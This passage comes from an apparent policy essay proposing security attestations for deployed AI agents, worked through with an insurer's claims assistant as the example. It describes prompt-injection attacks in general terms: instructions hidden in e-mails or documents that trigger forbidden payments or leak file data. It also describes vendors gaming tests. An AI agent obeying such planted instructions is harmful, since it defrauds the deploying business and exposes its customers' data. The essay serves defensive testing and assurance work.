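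Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported. Even so, the gap is a reason for caution about printing a single letter on a certificate, since it appeared even though participants could click through to the evidence.

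### What the standards bodies have written

The furthest advanced of the formal standards is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from a European standards organisation. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. It separates what companies "shall" do from what they "should" do:

- Developers shall test a system's security before releasing it, and the company that deploys the system shall test it before use, with the developer's support.
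- Both should use independent testers, and developers should share their findings with the deploying company.
- Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

ETSI sets no maximum attack success rate, and the insurer's vendor could follow every mandatory rule while using only its own staff as testers and without sharing the results. However, one mandatory rule would help the insurer by requiring developers to tell deploying companies about security threats they can't resolve.

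Woolslayer (2026), in *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, expects ETSI's standard to influence audits and purchases, although it isn't itself a legal requirement. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells AI red teaming, and describes retesting after major updates as required, but the standard only recommends it. ETSI's planned companion document on assessing whether a system conforms was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

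ISO and IEC are working more directly on red teaming. Their *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, registered as a project in April 2025 but not yet published, will give guidance on planning and carrying out red-team assessments. A related draft, *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, builds on it and covers how to interpret and document results. Their draft *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2026) is for people who design certification schemes, so it may eventually shape an attestation like the one proposed here.

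In the United States, NIST is working on a shared vocabulary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). It is meant to inform later standards. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (ExecutiveGov) reports that another NIST publication offers statistical models for benchmark results, because testers often fail to quantify uncertainty. *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that NIST has also been preparing a cybersecurity profile for AI, with controls suited to different kinds of system.

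None of this yet gives buyers a form they can request. The rest of the design has to come from what worked and what failed in existing schemes.

### Separate claims, with a minimum

The attestation should report each robustness claim separately and give no overall grade. A single grade would hide the difference between a false payment and a leaked file, which cost the insurer very different amounts. FAR.AI's idea of a minimum is still worth keeping, and for products that pay claims, the scheme could require that no attack in its standard set repeatedly cause a forbidden payment. A buyer should reject or restrict a product that fails to meet the minimum, and look more closely at one that passes.

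Leaving a grade out of the attestation won't stop vendors from inventing one, as they did with MITRE's results. The scheme should therefore require any advertisement to state which claim was tested, on which version of the model, and when.

A brokerage with ten employees could fairly object that it has nobody who can interpret confidence bounds. It can use the minimum to rule out the worst products, but it gets little help choosing among the rest. A competing scheme that offered a simple letter grade would probably sell better.

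### Public methods, fresh attacks

If testers publish the exact attacks, vendors will prepare for those attacks, as some did for MITRE's evaluation. But if the test is entirely secret, nobody outside can judge whether it is any good.

One possible compromise, using FAR.AI's building blocks, is to publish the method and draw new attacks for each test. The blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations, so two random samples of 1,000 would almost never share an attack. A vendor that trained its product to resist the whole collection would make it safer, at least against static attacks of these kinds. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST's platform will also grade models on exclusive data, which vendors don't already have.

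Secret attacks don't stay secret for long, because the test runs them on the vendor's and the developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest planting marked data, which could later reveal that a company had trained on it. Neither measure would detect an engineer who read the attacks and remembered the ideas.

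Changing the test also makes results from different quarters harder to compare. Testers can address this by repeating a small fixed set of older attacks and reporting those results separately. Emmerson and colleagues similarly run the original benchmark items for reference but leave them out of the grade, because models may have seen them in training.

A standard could also freeze methods in a field that changes every few months. Brundage and colleagues recommend stable goals and flexible methods, so the standard could fix the form and the claims and leave the attacks to an annex that the scheme updates each quarter. ETSI's text names no particular attacks, so it will stay current for longer, but two products with very different attack success rates can both conform to it. An annex avoids that problem, but somebody has to decide quickly what goes into it, and many of the people who know enough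 to do so work for developers or testing companies.

### The product as sold, plus the buyer's settings

The assessor should test the deployed system. Like the insurer's first report, an attestation for the model alone would be little help with the claim about payments.

But a vendor with 200 customers can't pay for 200 attestations. It could commission one for a reference configuration, with the tools on and the usual permissions, and list the settings that customers may change without affecting the result. Each customer would then test only what it does differently. ETSI divides the work similarly, requiring tests from both the developer and the deploying company.

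Two changes that are each harmless alone can be dangerous together. If a buyer connects a new folder of documents and also lets the assistant reply without approval, an attacker might hide instructions in a document and get private data back in a reply. Nobody can list every such combination in advance, so a buyer that changes several settings should test them together.

### Who chooses, pays and checks the assessor

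An attestation scheme could copy the arrangement that made factory auditors in Gujarat more accurate. Vendors would pay into a pool, and the scheme would pay a fixed fee to an assessor chosen at random from those qualified for that type of product. A second team would repeat a sample of the tests. It could also plant faults, for example by switching off the payee check in a test copy to see whether the assessor noticed.

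The supply of skilled testers limits this plan. A draw among only three qualified firms provides little randomness, and a vendor may have good reason to keep one of them away from its secrets. Brundage and colleagues accept payment by the audited company at the lower levels, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result, but want someone else to pay at level 3. They also recommend that auditors avoid depending on any one client. Other professions often limit a single client's share to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Such a limit would be hard to meet for auditors of the few leading developers, but easier for those who test claims assistants and similar products, because there are many more vendors.

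No such pool exists for AI agents. Until one does, the simplest improvement is for the buyer, or several buyers together, to choose the assessor, even if the vendor pays part of the fee.

Small vendors may not be able to afford any of this. A $300,000 audit at level 1 would cost a start-up with 20 customers $15,000 per customer. But testing one product against three claims takes much less work than auditing a leading developer, and FAR.AI's tests showed that automated attacks are cheap.

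Adaptive tests need skilled people, who are still expensive. The scheme could subsidise small vendors from the pool, but it should not offer them a cheaper test under the same name, because that would encourage the kind of shortcuts that Delve is accused of taking.

### Failed and abandoned tests

A product with a true attack success rate of 1% per try has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent attacks without any of them succeeding. If the vendor commissions five such tests and publishes only the best, the chance of a clean report rises to about 22%.

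Each test should be registered before it starts, with the model version, the claims being tested and the planned number of attacks. The scheme should then publish an outcome for every registered test, including those the vendor stopped. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering test plans in advance so that nobody can choose the criteria after seeing the results. They also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, so the attestation should record such refusals.

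Vendors can still rehearse in private and register only when they expect to pass. Rehearsal does some good, since a vendor that finds and fixes faults has a better product, and fresh attacks in the registered test make it less useful for cheating. It is harder to stop vendors from withdrawing, as several did from MITRE's evaluation. The registration rule will work only if enough buyers refuse to accept unregistered tests.

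Publishing failures could also help attackers. An attestation can give counts for each claim and withhold the wording of the attacks, but an old idea often works again in new wording, so a line such as "hidden text in Spanish attachments succeeded twice" would show a criminal where to start.

The scheme could withhold such details until the vendor has fixed the fault, for at most perhaps 90 days. Other buyers of the same model would go without a useful warning during the delay, and some faults in language models have no complete fix. Existing customers should get the details immediately, under a confidentiality agreement.

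### How long it lasts and who is liable

The attestation should end when a stated condition fails or after 12 months, whichever comes first. If it ended only after a fixed period, a flawed model could keep its attestation, just as a flawed version of an encryption module could keep its certificate. Brundage and colleagues propose a live record that shows when a change has put a certification under review. If a vendor updates its product every week, its attestation might always be under review, so the scheme should let small changes through after a regression test, although the assessor will sometimes misjudge which changes are small.

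Liability should depend on what each party knows. The assessor should be liable for its account of the test, the vendor for its description of the system, and the buyer for the risk it accepted. An assessor shouldn't be liable merely because an attack later succeeds. An assessor that issues 100 attestations with 95% bounds can expect up to five in which the true rate exceeds the bound, even if all its work is sound.

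Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, who have much less money than developers, will refuse to examine the riskiest systems if they could be sued for enormous losses. A developer might also sue over an honest report that lowered its share price. They propose legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as either the auditor or the developer remains liable for any harm. Capping the assessor's liability, at ten times its fee for example, would be a workable start, though it would cover far less than the losses from a large leak. The attestation should name the buyers who are entitled to rely on it, because a buyer that didn't hire the assessor may otherwise have trouble suing it.

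### A specimen for the claims assistant

Suppose the insurer's tester adds a week of adaptive attacks to its 300 fixed ones and writes up everything as an attestation.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Claims assistant 4.2 in the insurer's configuration: payment tool on, $2,000 limit, access to one claim's file at a time. The vendor named the model and its reasoning setting; the assessor did not verify them. |
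| Claims tested | 1. An outsider's e-mail cannot cause a payment that the claims rules forbid. 2. An outsider's e-mail cannot make the assistant send file details to anyone not named on the policy. 3. Staff notice either event within one working day. |
| Attackers' access | E-mail with attachments. The attackers knew the claims rules but not the assistant's instructions. |
| Attempt budget | Fixed attacks: 60 ideas in five wordings each, 200 messages in English and 100 in Spanish. Adaptive attacks: two experienced testers for five days, who could see every reply. |
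| Results with bounds | Claim 1: no forbidden payments in 300 fixed attacks. The 95% upper bound is 1.0% per try if all were independent and 4.9% if each idea counts once. Claim 2: no leaks found; the bounds are 1.1% and 5.3%. Adaptive attacks: no successes, and no rate calculated. Claim 3: failed on 9 December, when staff took three working days; met on 16 December, when they noticed the same day. |
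| Limits outside the model | The assessor tried to open 40 other files with the assistant's login. The database refused every time. |
| Judge error | Payments: the dummy account's records, with no known errors. Leaks: a search for planted details, which found 46 of 50 staged leaks. The bounds for claim 2 allow for the 8% it missed. |
| Exclusions | Forged documents that satisfy every claims rule; stolen staff logins; other languages; attacks on the vendor's or developer's own computers |
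| Registration | Registered on 7 December 2026. No other registered tests of this version. A mail failure interrupted 12 attacks, and the assessor repeated them. |
| Level of assurance | Limited: two weeks, with no access to the model's internals |
| Conflicts of interest | The insurer chose the assessor and paid a fixed fee of $40,000. The vendor supplied 6% of the assessor's income last year. The lead assessor owns no shares in the vendor or the developer. |
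| Validity ends | When the model, reasoning setting, tools or permissions change; when new instructions affect payments or disclosure; when the one-file limit fails a check; on 21 December 2027 at the latest |
| Liability | The assessor answers to the insurer for its account of the test, up to $400,000. The vendor answers for its description of the system. |
| Signature | The lead assessor, by name, 21 December 2026 |

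Under the second bound in claim 1, the head of claims would have to sign a weaker claim for the insurer's records. At 4.9% per try, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed about 63% of the time, so the test would no longer support the claim that such an attacker succeeds less than one time in five. The purchase would still make sense because of the one-file limit. The expected loss at this bound would be about $190,000 a year, which is less than the $340,000 that remains of the saving.

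The result for claim 3 deserves more attention than the table gives it, because staff with only an even chance of noticing a false payment on the same day would still have passed the second attempt half the time. The insurer should repeat that check several times before relying on the accounts team.

A second insurer could use part of this attestation if it bought the same version with the same tools, because the results of the fixed and adaptive attacks would give it some information about the assistant. It would have to check its own database limits and staff, and agree with the assessor in writing, before relying on any of the attestation.
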